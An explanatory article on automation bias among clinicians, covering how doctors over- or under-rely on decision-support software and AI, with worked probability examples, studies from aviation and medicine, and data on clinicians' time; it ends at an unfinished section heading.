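# Automation bias among clinicians and why medicine invites AI decision support

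## Automation bias and clinical uncertainty explained

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, which leads users to repeat the machine's errors. Psychologists coined the term in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits. In medicine it applies to clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. Simple versions check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. Newer ones read scans, estimate a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or answer diagnostic questions in ordinary language. Patients can be harmed when clinicians follow wrong advice or dismiss correct advice.

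In an invented case, a junior doctor is covering an emergency department at three in the morning. A 78-year-old who takes a blood thinner has fallen and hit their head. The doctor thinks the brain scan is clear, but the department's software has drawn a box around a bright spot and labelled it as bleeding. The radiologist is asleep at home, and six other patients are waiting.

If the spot is a harmless fleck of calcium, a doctor who defers to the box and reverses the blood thinner puts the patient at risk of a clot for no benefit. Researchers call acting on wrong machine advice a commission error. This case is also a negative consultation, in which a clinician changes a correct first judgement to a wrong one after seeing advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. This would happen if the scan showed a thin bleed, the software marked nothing, and the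 doctor flicked through the images and sent the patient home.

People can make commission errors even when they see contrary evidence. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, describes a real incident in which a doctor ordered Dilantin, an anti-seizure drug, but the screen of the ward's automated dispensing cabinet showed diltiazem, a heart drug, at the same dose. The nurse noticed that the screen and the patient's medication record disagreed, and assumed the screen was correct. Staff caught the mistake the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

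Omission errors often go with complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may grow less vigilant because a tool rarely errs. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 paper, people are least likely to catch a machine's mistakes when it has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. The doctor in the example meets at least two of those conditions.

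Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. It varies in degree, which is easiest to see with numbers. If a doctor would have estimated a bleed at 10 millilitres but writes down 20 after seeing the software's figure of 30, that figure has acted as an anchor. Researchers call the size of the shift, as a fraction of the gap between the doctor's own estimate and the software's, the weight of advice. Here it is one half. Whether a shift of that size is a mistake depends on how accurate the software is.

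### Ignoring advice that is right

Underreliance means rejecting or discounting correct machine advice. If the box on the first scan were correct and the doctor dismissed it because the last five boxes had marked nothing important, the patient would go home bleeding. Doctors commonly dismiss advice for this reason. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a 2025 review, links frequent, unspecific alerts to alert fatigue and low trust.

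Underreliance may be the larger problem in some settings. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which underreliance was more common and more consequential than following bad advice. It also cites a randomised experiment in which biased predictions made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, so the evidence is mixed.

The aim, then, is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Good results alone do not prove that a clinician does this because, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well just by complying. To test whether people can tell good advice from bad, researchers have to record people's own judgments before showing them the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the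 possible outcomes in this way. Its categories, with underreliance added, are as follows.

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changed to match the advice | Negative consultation |
| Wrong | Right | Changed to match the advice | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Kept | Underreliance |

The table omits cases in which the clinician and the software agree from the start, because the final decision then can't be used to tell whether the clinician relied on the software. Agreement may still strengthen the clinician's judgement, which is called decision reinforcement, and AHRQ notes that clinicians may examine an output less thoroughly when it matches what they already think. If both are wrong, the doctor may not ring the radiologist. A study that counts only changed answers will miss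 this effect.

### Origin in aviation research

The idea of automation bias comes from work that the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka did with NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1990s. The aviation industry had been automating flight to reduce human error, and they suspected that automated aids would also create new errors. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that tested this. Eighty undergraduates used a flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that was meant to announce when something needed a response. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the gauges were completely reliable but the aid was not.

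Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though their instruments showed otherwise. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so blind faith does not explain these errors. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. An aid can therefore be worth having even if it causes errors that people would not otherwise make, and the medical research shows the same tension.

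Medicine had its own automated readers by then, and studies of them already contained evidence of the problem, often as a side result. Goddard (2012) systematically reviewed this evidence in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis at City University London, and published a journal version with two co-authors the same year. Goddard kept 74 of 13,821 papers, of which about thirty concerned health care and 26 aviation. The medical papers mainly covered software that marks suspicious areas on images and computer readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs), the traces of the heart's electrical activity. In most of the 74, people performed better with support than without it.

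Five years later, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the field with stricter criteria in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, including only studies whose participants could do the task by hand and check the machine's output. Of 890 papers, 40 qualified, and only six of those were about health care. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had generally held that automation bias arises only when people do several things at once. Lyell and Coiera found it in single tasks too, typically diagnosis, where checking the advice was hard. Seeing one patient at a time in a quiet room would therefore not remove the problem in medicine. They also criticized the studies for reporting the bias in very different ways and rarely testing it against a control group.

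### Two figures that measure different things

Later work repeats two figures from this period, both found in Goddard's review: negative consultations in 6 to 11% of cases, and a 26% higher risk of a wrong decision after wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) credits the 26% figure to Lyell and Coiera, but Goddard calculated it.

The range of 6 to 11% comes from four studies in which clinicians answered a case, consulted a system and answered again. The rates were 6, 7, 8 and 11%. In the study with a rate of 8%, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 21 of 272 cases. The denominator is every case, including those where the system was right or the clinician was wrong to begin with. None of the four studies had a control group for this outcome, so clinicians might have made some of these changes without any advice. In the study with the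 highest rate, the "system" was whatever electronic resources the physicians chose to search, rather than an adviser in the usual sense.

The 26% figure comes from pooling four other studies, three on ECG readings and one on nurses checking drug infusion orders. These studies compared people who saw an erroneous computer output with people who did the same task without it. Those who saw the output made errors in 231 of 427 decisions (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those who did not. With each study weighted, the pooled risk ratio is 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). The 26% is therefore a relative increase over an error rate that was already high. In absolute terms, the wrong output added about 12 errors per 100 decisions.

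The two figures have different denominators, so the threefold difference between them doesn't mean that one method found three times as much bias as the other. The first is a share of all cases, so it rises or falls with how often the system errs. The second is a share of only the cases where the system erred. For example, if every 100 wrong outputs lead to 12 extra errors, a system that is wrong in one case in ten adds about 1.2 errors per 100 cases overall, while a system that is wrong half the time adds six.

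The difficulty of the cases also distorts the ratio. In the ECG study that carried the most weight, unaided readers made the error in 40 of 57 readings, so even if every aided reader had followed the wrong report, the ratio could not have gone much above 1.4. With easier traces, it could have been far larger.

Goddard considered negative consultations the clearest sign of automation bias because they show that a person changed a correct answer to a wrong one, whereas someone who is wrong after wrong advice may have held the same view beforehand. The controlled comparison cannot identify who switched, but it accounts for people who would have erred anyway. Neither figure measures the system's benefit. In the study with 6% negative consultations, clinicians reached the correct diagnosis only after consulting the system in 12% of cases, a net gain of six percentage points.

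These historical baselines come from tools much simpler than current ones. But Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of about 7% when they tested pathologists with a modern image model.

### Kinds of clinical uncertainty

Clinicians seek advice because they are often unsure and sometimes wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an estimate that diagnostic errors affect about 12 million adult outpatients in the United States each year, roughly one in twenty. Another estimate is that such errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 people there each year. How much the advice could help depends on what the clinician is unsure about.

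Some uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome. A patient on blood thinners who has had a fall may have a clear scan tonight and still start to bleed tomorrow, as a few such patients do. No adviser can remove that uncertainty. A good one can estimate the risk, which helps the doctor decide whether to admit the patient or send them home, but a patient sent home with a risk of one in a hundred may still bleed.

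Uncertainty can also come from the evidence. There may be no earlier scan for comparison, or the patient's account of the fall may conflict with the neighbour's. Advice can help to weigh conflicting findings and suggest which test would settle the matter, but it cannot supply the missing scan. One danger is that software may produce an equally definite output whether or not it has the information it needs. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a model that confidently predicts a low risk of cancer in a case unlike those it learned from.

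Uncertainty can also come from gaps in the clinician's own knowledge. For example, a doctor may never have learned what normal calcium looks like on a brain scan, though a specialist would know. Advice can help most with this kind of uncertainty. Sánchez reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biased thinking does, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results. Decision support should therefore help most when it supplies knowledge without adding to the clinician's mental load, though Sánchez found no study that tested this directly.

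A gap in knowledge also makes advice harder to check. A doctor who doesn't know what the bright spot is needs the label most, but is also least able to see when it is wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a framework paper of September 2026, similarly suggests that ambiguity and time pressure may increase both the need for support and the risk of overreliance. Checking also takes time, known as verification cost, and the doctor has little to spare at three in the morning.

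### Forms of decision support

Alerts are the oldest widespread form of decision support. They fire when an order breaks a fixed rule, such as a dose limit or a ban on combining two drugs, so they mostly guard against lapses and gaps in knowledge. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found both omission and commission errors with such alerts, but also far fewer prescribing errors when the alerts were correct.

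Image-reading software marks or labels findings on scans, slides or live video from inside the bowel, and automated ECG interpretation does the same for heart traces. Clinicians can in principle check the output against the same image or trace, but when the software marks nothing, they may make an omission error by missing a finding that is there.

Risk scores combine facts about a patient into a probability or a grade. The cardiology editorial *Você Vai Avisá-los Quando Estiverem Errados* (Bittencourt, 2025) gives the Framingham score for heart disease as an early example. Hospitals now run models that continuously estimate which patients are developing sepsis. A single outcome can hardly show that a score was wrong, since some patients with a 10% risk will fall ill even if the score is perfect.

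Large language models are AI systems that are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language. They can propose diagnoses, suggest tests or draft a message to a patient, and AHRQ describes the clinician's role as shifting from decision-maker to reviewer of such outputs. Unlike the older tools, they let a clinician ask about any kind of uncertainty. They reply in the same fluent prose whether the answer is settled fact, disputed evidence or a guess about what will happen to the patient.

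## When following advice is reasonable and when it is bias

A doctor can reason well and still act on a false alarm, so a bad result does not prove that the doctor was biased. Researchers need a standard for how much weight a machine's advice deserved before they can call a doctor's reliance on it excessive. Part of that standard comes from the threshold model, which the American physicians Pauker and Kassirer developed to determine how sure a doctor should be of a diagnosis before treating it.

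### The treatment threshold

The model weighs what treatment does for people who have the disease against what it does to people who don't. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) set it out in *The threshold model revisited*, the benefit B is how much better a patient with the disease fares with treatment than without it. The harm H is how much worse a patient without the disease fares with treatment than without it. If the probability of disease is p, treating gains p × B on average and costs (1 − p) × H. The two balance at

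p = H / (H + B)

and above that point the doctor should treat. When the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria as a case for a low threshold, because it can kill and needs quick action. For chemotherapy in a patient with a suspicious spot on the lung, doctors want to be nearly certain.

In the brain scan example, suppose that reversing the blood thinner would harm a patient who isn't bleeding as much as it would help one who is, so the threshold for treating is a 50% chance of a bleed. The doctor thinks the chance is 20% and would not reverse the drug. Then the software marks the scan. Suppose it marks 90% of bleeds (its sensitivity) and leaves 85% of clear scans unmarked (its specificity). Among 100 patients like this one, 20 have a bleed, and the software marks 18 of them. It also marks 12 of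 the 80 without a bleed. So 18 of the 30 marked patients, or 60%, are bleeding, and the doctor should now treat.

That decision will be wrong in four out of ten cases. These are commission errors, but they are not evidence of automation bias.

But the 85% figure is an average over many kinds of patient. Suppose the software wrongly flags far more scans in old people with flecks of calcium in the brain, like this patient, marking 40% of their clear scans. It then flags 18 patients with a bleed and 32 without, so the probability of a bleed after a flag is only 36%. A doctor who still reverses the drug has given the flag more weight than it warrants here. It is harder to say whether that is bias or ignorance, because a doctor on a night shift may have no way to learn the 40% figure.

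With the original specificity, an unmarked scan lowers the chance of a bleed from 20% to about 3%. Sending the patient home may be reasonable, though it will occasionally be an omission error.

Often the doctor can also find out more before deciding. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for that situation. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat if it is above the upper one, and test first if it is in between. Calling the radiologist counts as a test, and it is most useful when the flag has left the probability close to the treatment threshold, as both 36% and 60% are.

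Doctors do seem to reason roughly along these lines. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, all but two of them practising physicians, written cases of a suspected clot in the lung and of leukaemia. In the clot cases, the probability of disease stayed at 50%, and fewer participants chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell. The researchers had told them what the threshold should be, which made the model's predictions easier to match. Even so, a version of the model that included intuition and anticipated regret fitted their choices better than the plain calculation did. Even without a computer's advice, a doctor who dreads missing a bleed more than causing a clot will act on weaker evidence than the formula allows.

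Risk scores that predict an event need a different formula. When treatment is meant to prevent the event that defines the disease, the original model counts that event twice. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues compare the patient's untreated risk with the treatment's harm divided by the fraction of events it prevents. If a drug seriously harms 2% of patients and prevents 80% of equally serious clots, treatment does more good than harm once the risk of a clot exceeds 2.5%. If the score is accurate, a doctor who treats a patient with a score of 5% is making a sound decision, though it may look credulous because 95 in 100 such patients would never have had the clot.

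### When the doctor and the software agree

Agreement ought to make a doctor more confident. How much more depends on whether the two could have made the same mistake.

Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question about a scan correctly in 80% of cases, and an AI looking at the same scan does so in 90%. If their errors are independent, both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%, so they agree in 74% of cases, and 2.7% of those agreements are wrong. But a blurred image may mislead them both. If both are wrong in 6% of cases, both are right in 76%, and 7.3% of their agreements are wrong.

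Either figure is well below the doctor's own error rate of 20%, so some decision reinforcement is justified. The doctor becomes overconfident by relying on the first figure when the second one applies. Shared errors also make disagreement more informative. In this example, the AI is right in 69% of disagreements if the errors are independent and in 78% if they overlap.

Economists use the term correlation neglect for treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show how large the resulting error can be. In their example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise false alarms in 1% of healthy people. The probability of disease is 6.5% after one positive reading and 83.1% after two independent ones. If the AI had read the same X-ray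 in the same way as the doctor, the probability would still be 6.5% after both readings.

The same six researchers developed the idea further in November 2026 in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They prove that when the AI's evidence overlaps heavily with a person's own, a more capable AI can make someone who ignores the overlap less accurate, because there is more shared evidence to count twice. The loss can be small. By their formula, a doctor who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 79.5% of the time with an AI that is right 69% of the time and draws four-fifths of its evidence from what the doctor already knows. Distrust can offset the error, since someone who discounts the AI also discounts the evidence counted twice.

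Kong and colleagues then fitted the model to data from 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with a language model. The AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet people gave it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The researchers could hardly estimate how much people double-counted the evidence they shared with the AI, because there was too little of it. Both errors seem to occur in medicine. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a 2023 study found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap with their own information.

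Some clinicians say that AI reinforces their existing judgment. One participant in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of AI information in treatment decisions, planned to give a patient fluids before a drug to raise blood pressure, and said an AI prediction "made me more confident in my plan". Many others agreed with the AI but denied that it had influenced them, and an interview can't establish whether it had. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues call it the worst case when the physician and the AI agree on a wrong answer, because nothing alerts the physician to the problem.

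### What a check costs

Checking catches some of these errors, but it takes time. Suppose a check takes four minutes and catches 80% of errors. If 5% of the advice is wrong, checking 100 pieces of it takes 400 minutes and catches four errors on average, or one every 100 minutes. If only 1% is wrong, catching one error takes an average of 500 minutes, and if 0.1% is wrong, it takes more than 83 hours.

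Catching a brain bleed may be worth eight hours of a doctor's time, but that leaves the doctor eight fewer hours for other patients, including the six waiting in the emergency department.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, calculates how much checking is worthwhile. In its model, each further minute of checking is less likely to turn up an error, so a sensible person stops when the remaining risk no longer justifies the time. In the paper's example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten minutes to repair, while a missed error loses 600 minutes. The best checking time is then about nine minutes if 5% of outputs are wrong, 50 seconds if 1% are, and zero if fewer than about 0.85% are.

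As long as some checking is worthwhile, the share of outputs with an undetected error stays at 0.85% however much the software improves, because the person uses the whole improvement to save time. Better software makes the work safer only once it is good enough that nobody should check it.

A rational person would therefore become somewhat less vigilant as a system improves. This becomes bias when vigilance falls further than the error rate and the stakes justify, and clinicians seldom know the error rate. Someone who has seen 50 correct outputs in a row still can't rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate of nearly 6%. Lijo calculates that showing that the rate is below 0.85% would take 352 checked outputs without an error. Few clinicians will check that many outputs carefully, and once they stop checking, they stop learning whether the software was right.

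This is one reason to keep checking a good system occasionally. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, suggests that as errors become rarer, checking becomes less useful for catching them and more useful for keeping people's trust accurate. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites evidence that people who have seen an aid make mistakes check it more. It also proposes that people may learn less about judging for themselves from an assistant that is always right, since copying it is sensible.

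In Lijo's example, overestimating the software's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. If the software is wrong in more than about 8.5% of cases, a person who thinks it ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task after counting the errors that get through. Someone who thinks it ten times less reliable loses seven minutes. These figures are not enough to favour suspicion, because the model assumes that a suspicious person only checks for too long. It leaves out the harm a suspicious doctor may do by dismissing a correct warning.

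Some errors also take more work to find than others. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that quick checks catch the obvious errors and that the rest need slower work, such as redoing the task or consulting an expert. The doctor can look at the bright spot again in seconds but will probably reach the same view, so only the radiologist offers a strong check. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that in many decision-support settings people effectively cannot verify the output independently before they have to decide, whereas a chatbot's user can look a fact up. Looking up facts helps with a drug dose, but much less with a judgement about a particular patient.

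### Measuring how far people move

When advice and answers are numbers, researchers can measure reliance more finely than by counting changed answers. If I is a person's first estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, then

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

The doctor who moved from 10 to 20 millilitres after seeing a figure of 30 scores 10/20, or 0.5. A doctor who instead drops to zero scores −0.5, and one who overshoots to 40 scores 1.5. Researchers often clip negative scores to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the true size of the effect. The formula has no value when the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero, so it can't detect decision reinforcement.

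A normalised form keeps every score between 0 and 1:

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

It does so by ignoring the direction of the change. The doctor who moved away from the advice, from 10 to zero, now scores 0.25, the same as a doctor who moved from 10 towards the advice and stopped at 15. If the advice equals the first estimate and the doctor then changes that estimate, the score is 0.5 whatever the size of the change.

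Neither score is enough to show whether someone relied too much on advice. Rosbach and colleagues give 50% as the usual rational weight for independent, well-meant advice, and report that people typically move only about 30% of the way toward it. They also cite a study in which general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved 54% of the way. But 50% is the right weight only if the person and the adviser are equally accurate. If the software's typical error is half the doctor's and their errors are independent, the best weight is 80%, and a doctor who moves 54% of the way is underusing good advice. If the doctor's typical error is half the software's, the best weight is 20%, and the same doctor is relying far too much on the software.

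### Misuse and disuse

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) count negative consultations as misuse and underreliance as disuse when a diagnosis is either right or wrong. They pooled six of their own experiments, in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, ECGs and endoscopy videos. Participants recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. In most of the studies, the AI was right about 80% of the time.

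When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their answer in 28% of cases. Disuse, or rejecting correct advice, was a more common failure than following wrong advice. When the advice was correct, the odds that participants kept a wrong answer were roughly 1.75 to 2 times the odds that they corrected it. When the advice was wrong, the odds that they gave up a correct answer were only 16 to 22% of the odds that they kept it. These are ranges because the paper's text and its summary table give different values. The reported gain in accuracy from AI also differs, from 2 percentage points in the abstract to 3.5 in the results.

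Cabitza and colleagues conclude that automation bias was negligible, but their measure can't support that conclusion. A score of zero means that clinicians give up correct answers as often as they keep them, so a group that gave up correct answers 40% of the time would still score below zero. Their finding that disuse was more frequent is better supported, though in two of the six studies the AI was less accurate than the average participant. Someone more accurate than the AI should often keep their own answer, and will sometimes keep a wrong one.

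They also propose a score for appropriate reliance, which came to 28%. That is less alarming than it sounds, because the denominator contains every case, and a case in which the clinician and the AI were both right counts as a success only if the clinician's confidence went up. A radiologist who was already sure of the correct answer, and whose confidence did not change, therefore lowers the score. The score rewards decision reinforcement whether or not the extra confidence was warranted. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that current evaluations often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians.

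The order also matters. All six experiments asked for the clinician's own answer first, which gives people a position to defend. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view. Software that marks a scan before the doctor opens it may produce less disuse and more misuse than Cabitza and colleagues found.

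### What the theory predicts

When time is short, each minute spent checking advice takes time from more important work, so people should check less. They may accept more advice or less as a result, because a hurried doctor can save time either by accepting advice already on the screen or by not opening a tool that needs typing. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which time pressure increased reliance and others in which it reduced it. Haste also makes the doctor's own reading less accurate, so the advice deserves more weight. A study that finds more reliance under time pressure therefore shows more bias only if it also shows that people became worse at telling good advice from bad.

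Experts should give advice less weight, because their own judgement is better. Amin and colleagues prove that, for someone who combines the evidence perfectly, the same AI adds less the more that person already knows. Experts can also check the advice faster. But an expert trained on the same kinds of image as the software may share more of its evidence, so its agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. People who trust their own judgement more than the machine also tend to discount its advice, whether or not their confidence is deserved. The theory therefore predicts fewer commission errors among experts and possibly more underreliance.

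Uncertainty should increase a doctor's reliance on advice, but only where the advice could change the decision. With a treatment threshold of 50%, the flag that raised the first doctor's estimate from 20% to 60% would raise another doctor's from 5% to only 24%, so the second doctor should not treat. A doctor who treats anyway has replaced their earlier judgement with the flag instead of combining the two. It is harder to predict who will be harmed, because the doctors who gain most from good advice may also be the least able to spot bad advice.

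High stakes can justify both checking advice more and following it more often. In Lijo's model, more checking is justified when an error would do more harm. In the threshold model, a larger benefit from treatment lowers the threshold for treating, so a doctor should act on weaker flags and will treat more false alarms. A careful doctor may therefore do both when a missed bleed could kill, and would look biased if judged by a count of wrong treatments.

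### Automation bias or bad information

Many experiments on automation bias plant errors in the advice and measure how much worse people do. In one trial, as NEJM Clinician summarised it, physicians did worse after ChatGPT advice with planted errors than after error-free advice. Responding to that trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute what such experiments show. They argue that the physicians did worse because the information was bad, and that bad information would do harm from any source, including human advisers.

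Both groups in the trial had the same kind of adviser and only the content of the advice differed, so the comparison can't show that the physicians would have resisted the same errors from a colleague. Jussupow and colleagues cite research in which incorrect advice from human advisers strongly influenced people even when they knew it was unreasonable.

The threshold model also supports their position. Even a perfectly rational doctor who follows a usually reliable adviser will do worse whenever the adviser is wrong. If researchers plant errors far more often than the real system makes them, they may be measuring the harm done by a habit that is sensible with the real system but not in the experiment.

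How much harm the habit does in practice depends on whether the doctor or the AI is better at the task. Amin and colleagues distinguish four regimes: augmentation, where the AI improves the person's decisions; impairment, where it worsens them; complementarity, where the two together outperform either alone; and automation, where the AI should replace the person's decision outright. According to Medical Economics, a JAMA essay of August 2026 argues that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, human correction is likely to make the AI's results worse. On such a task, a doctor who accepted every AI recommendation would do better on average than one who judged each case, but in a planted-error experiment the same doctor would make every error the researchers had planted.

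The reply to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu is strongest for omission errors. In Skitka's flight simulator, the aid gave no false information about the events it failed to announce, yet students who had it missed far more of those events than students who had only the gauges. Having the aid changed where students looked, which bad information doesn't easily explain. A colleague's advice could have a similar effect, but colleagues rarely check every scan and prescription the way software does.

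Doctors show automation bias when they trust a machine more than its reliability warrants, even if they trust it no more than they trust other people. Overrating their colleagues just as badly would be a second problem, and it wouldn't help patients whose doctors followed bad advice from the software. However, a study can show this excess trust only if it measures the machine's reliability, which a simple comparison of flawed with error-free advice does not do.

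Whether advice comes from a person or a machine may matter. Jussupow and colleagues cite studies in which people treated advice from systems very differently from human advice, sometimes trusting it less and sometimes more. Many systems present a guess and a certainty in the same way, without the hesitation a colleague can show. The 2022 endoscopy study *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* recommends treating an AI's opinion like that of a colleague with slightly different expertise. Doctors should weigh it by its track record and its confidence in the particular case, which requires manufacturers to display that confidence clearly.

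An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving clinicians identical advice under different labels. Some would be told it came from an AI and others that it came from a colleague, with the same stated record of accuracy. In both groups, the advice would be wrong as often as that record implied. A third group would get no advice. Everyone would record a first judgement, and the researchers would log how long each person spent checking.

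If wrong advice did equal harm under both labels, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right about commission errors. If the AI label made people accept more wrong advice but no more correct advice, that would be a bias specific to machines. If it raised acceptance of both equally, people would trust the AI more overall, and whether they trusted it too much would depend on its accuracy. Testing omission errors would also require the adviser to miss some findings without comment. Even then, the experiment would test only the effect of the label. Software also differs from a colleague in its speed and constant presence, and testing those effects would require a real system and a real colleague.

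## Studies of time, doubt and second opinions before AI

Before language models, clinicians left most of their questions about patients unanswered. *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* (Del Fiol, Workman and Gorman, 2014) reviewed 72 studies of such questions. In 11 of them, researchers interviewed clinicians after each visit and collected 7,012 questions. Clinicians raised an average of 0.57 questions per patient, pursued 51% of them and found answers to 78% of those they pursued. About a third of the questions concerned drug treatment, and a quarter concerned the possible cause of a symptom or test result.

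Multiplying these averages suggests that clinicians seeing 100 patients would have about 57 questions, look into 29 and answer 23. Of the 34 unanswered questions, they would not have looked into 28 and would have searched without success for answers to the other six.

The results behind the averages vary widely. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* cites studies of primary care that found between 0.07 and 1.85 questions per visit, and three American studies in which 45%, 64% and 70% of questions went unanswered. Clinicians also overestimate how often they pursue their questions. In *Unanswered clinical questions*, a survey of specialists and primary care providers, 88% said they often or always did so.

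Smartphones may have helped since then. In *Information‐seeking behaviour of primary care clinicians in Singapore at the point‐of‐care*, 29 of 45 doctors and nurses had questions during their consultations, and only four of those 29 still had unanswered questions later. But the study was small and counted people rather than questions.

### Why clinicians don't look

Del Fiol and colleagues found that the two main barriers were lack of time and doubt that a useful answer existed. The doubt seems mostly mistaken. Viegas Dias, Jasmins and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical questions in primary care*, asked 31 doctors at two Lisbon practices to write down the questions that came up in their appointments. Two of the researchers, both general practitioners (GPs), then tried to answer them online, allowing 30 minutes for each. They answered 191 of 206, nearly all from commercial summaries of the evidence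 such as UpToDate.

Only 11 of the 74 questions about a specific decision led to a strong recommendation, so an answer did not always settle what to do. The other 132 questions asked for general knowledge about a condition, test or treatment, and doctors with less than ten years' experience asked 99 of them. Advice can help most with such gaps in knowledge.

Lack of time is a better reason for clinicians not to look up answers. The median search took four minutes, and the researchers doing the searches had no patient in front of them. Viegas Dias and colleagues cite a "90 second rule", under which clinicians don't start a search they expect to take longer. They also estimate that a Portuguese family doctor has about 19 appointments a day, which would produce around ten questions. Answering them all at four minutes each would take about 40 minutes.

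### Where the time goes

*Global health worker visit time variation* (Murphy, Raza and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of how long patients spend with health workers. Visits averaged 13.4 minutes with GPs and 19.4 minutes with specialists. A four-minute search would take 30% of the average GP visit. Murphy and colleagues cite an earlier review which estimated that about half the world's population gets five minutes or less with a primary care physician, and the same search would take at least 80% of a visit that short. The studies differed so much that the averages are a poor guide to any one clinic, and most came from rich countries.

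*Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* describes 211 observed visits at clinics for American veterans. The in-person visits lasted 23.9 minutes on average, and clinicians spent 35% of that time, or about eight minutes, on the patient's electronic record.

More of this work happens outside the visit. In *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*, Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues (2024) analysed the software logs of 200,081 American physicians who used one company's record system. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, the physicians spent 5.8 hours actively working in the record. About 2.5 of those 5.8 hours fell outside clinic hours or on days without appointments. Reading patients' histories, which involves clinical thinking, took 1.1 of the 5.8 hours, but writing notes took 2.3.

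In emergency departments, physicians' time is also fragmented. For *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues, 2026), an observer shadowed 20 physicians for one shift each in a busy Los Angeles department in 2019. The physicians spent a median of 34% of the shift at a computer and 27% with patients. None stayed at a bedside for longer than 22 minutes at a stretch. After the shift, they spent a median of 1.3 more hours on the computer.

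Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018), in *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue*, followed 36 emergency physicians in Sydney for 120 hours and counted 7.9 interruptions an hour. If interruptions came at random at that rate, about 40% of four-minute searches would be interrupted at least once.

Whether interruptions harm patients is less certain. In the Sydney study, physicians made clinical errors such as choosing the wrong drug or dose 2.8 times as often when someone interrupted their prescribing. The estimate rests on only 27 clinical errors, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 6.5. Harder cases might also involve more interruptions and more errors.

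Studies disagree on whether interruptions lead to diagnostic errors. The three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* found no harm, but *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* cites a study in which radiology trainees were 12% more likely to make diagnostic errors in their reports after interruptions. In *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026) found 19 studies of distraction in emergency departments, but only one directly examined errors. Some interruptions are useful, such as a nurse reporting that a patient is getting worse.

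### Asking a colleague

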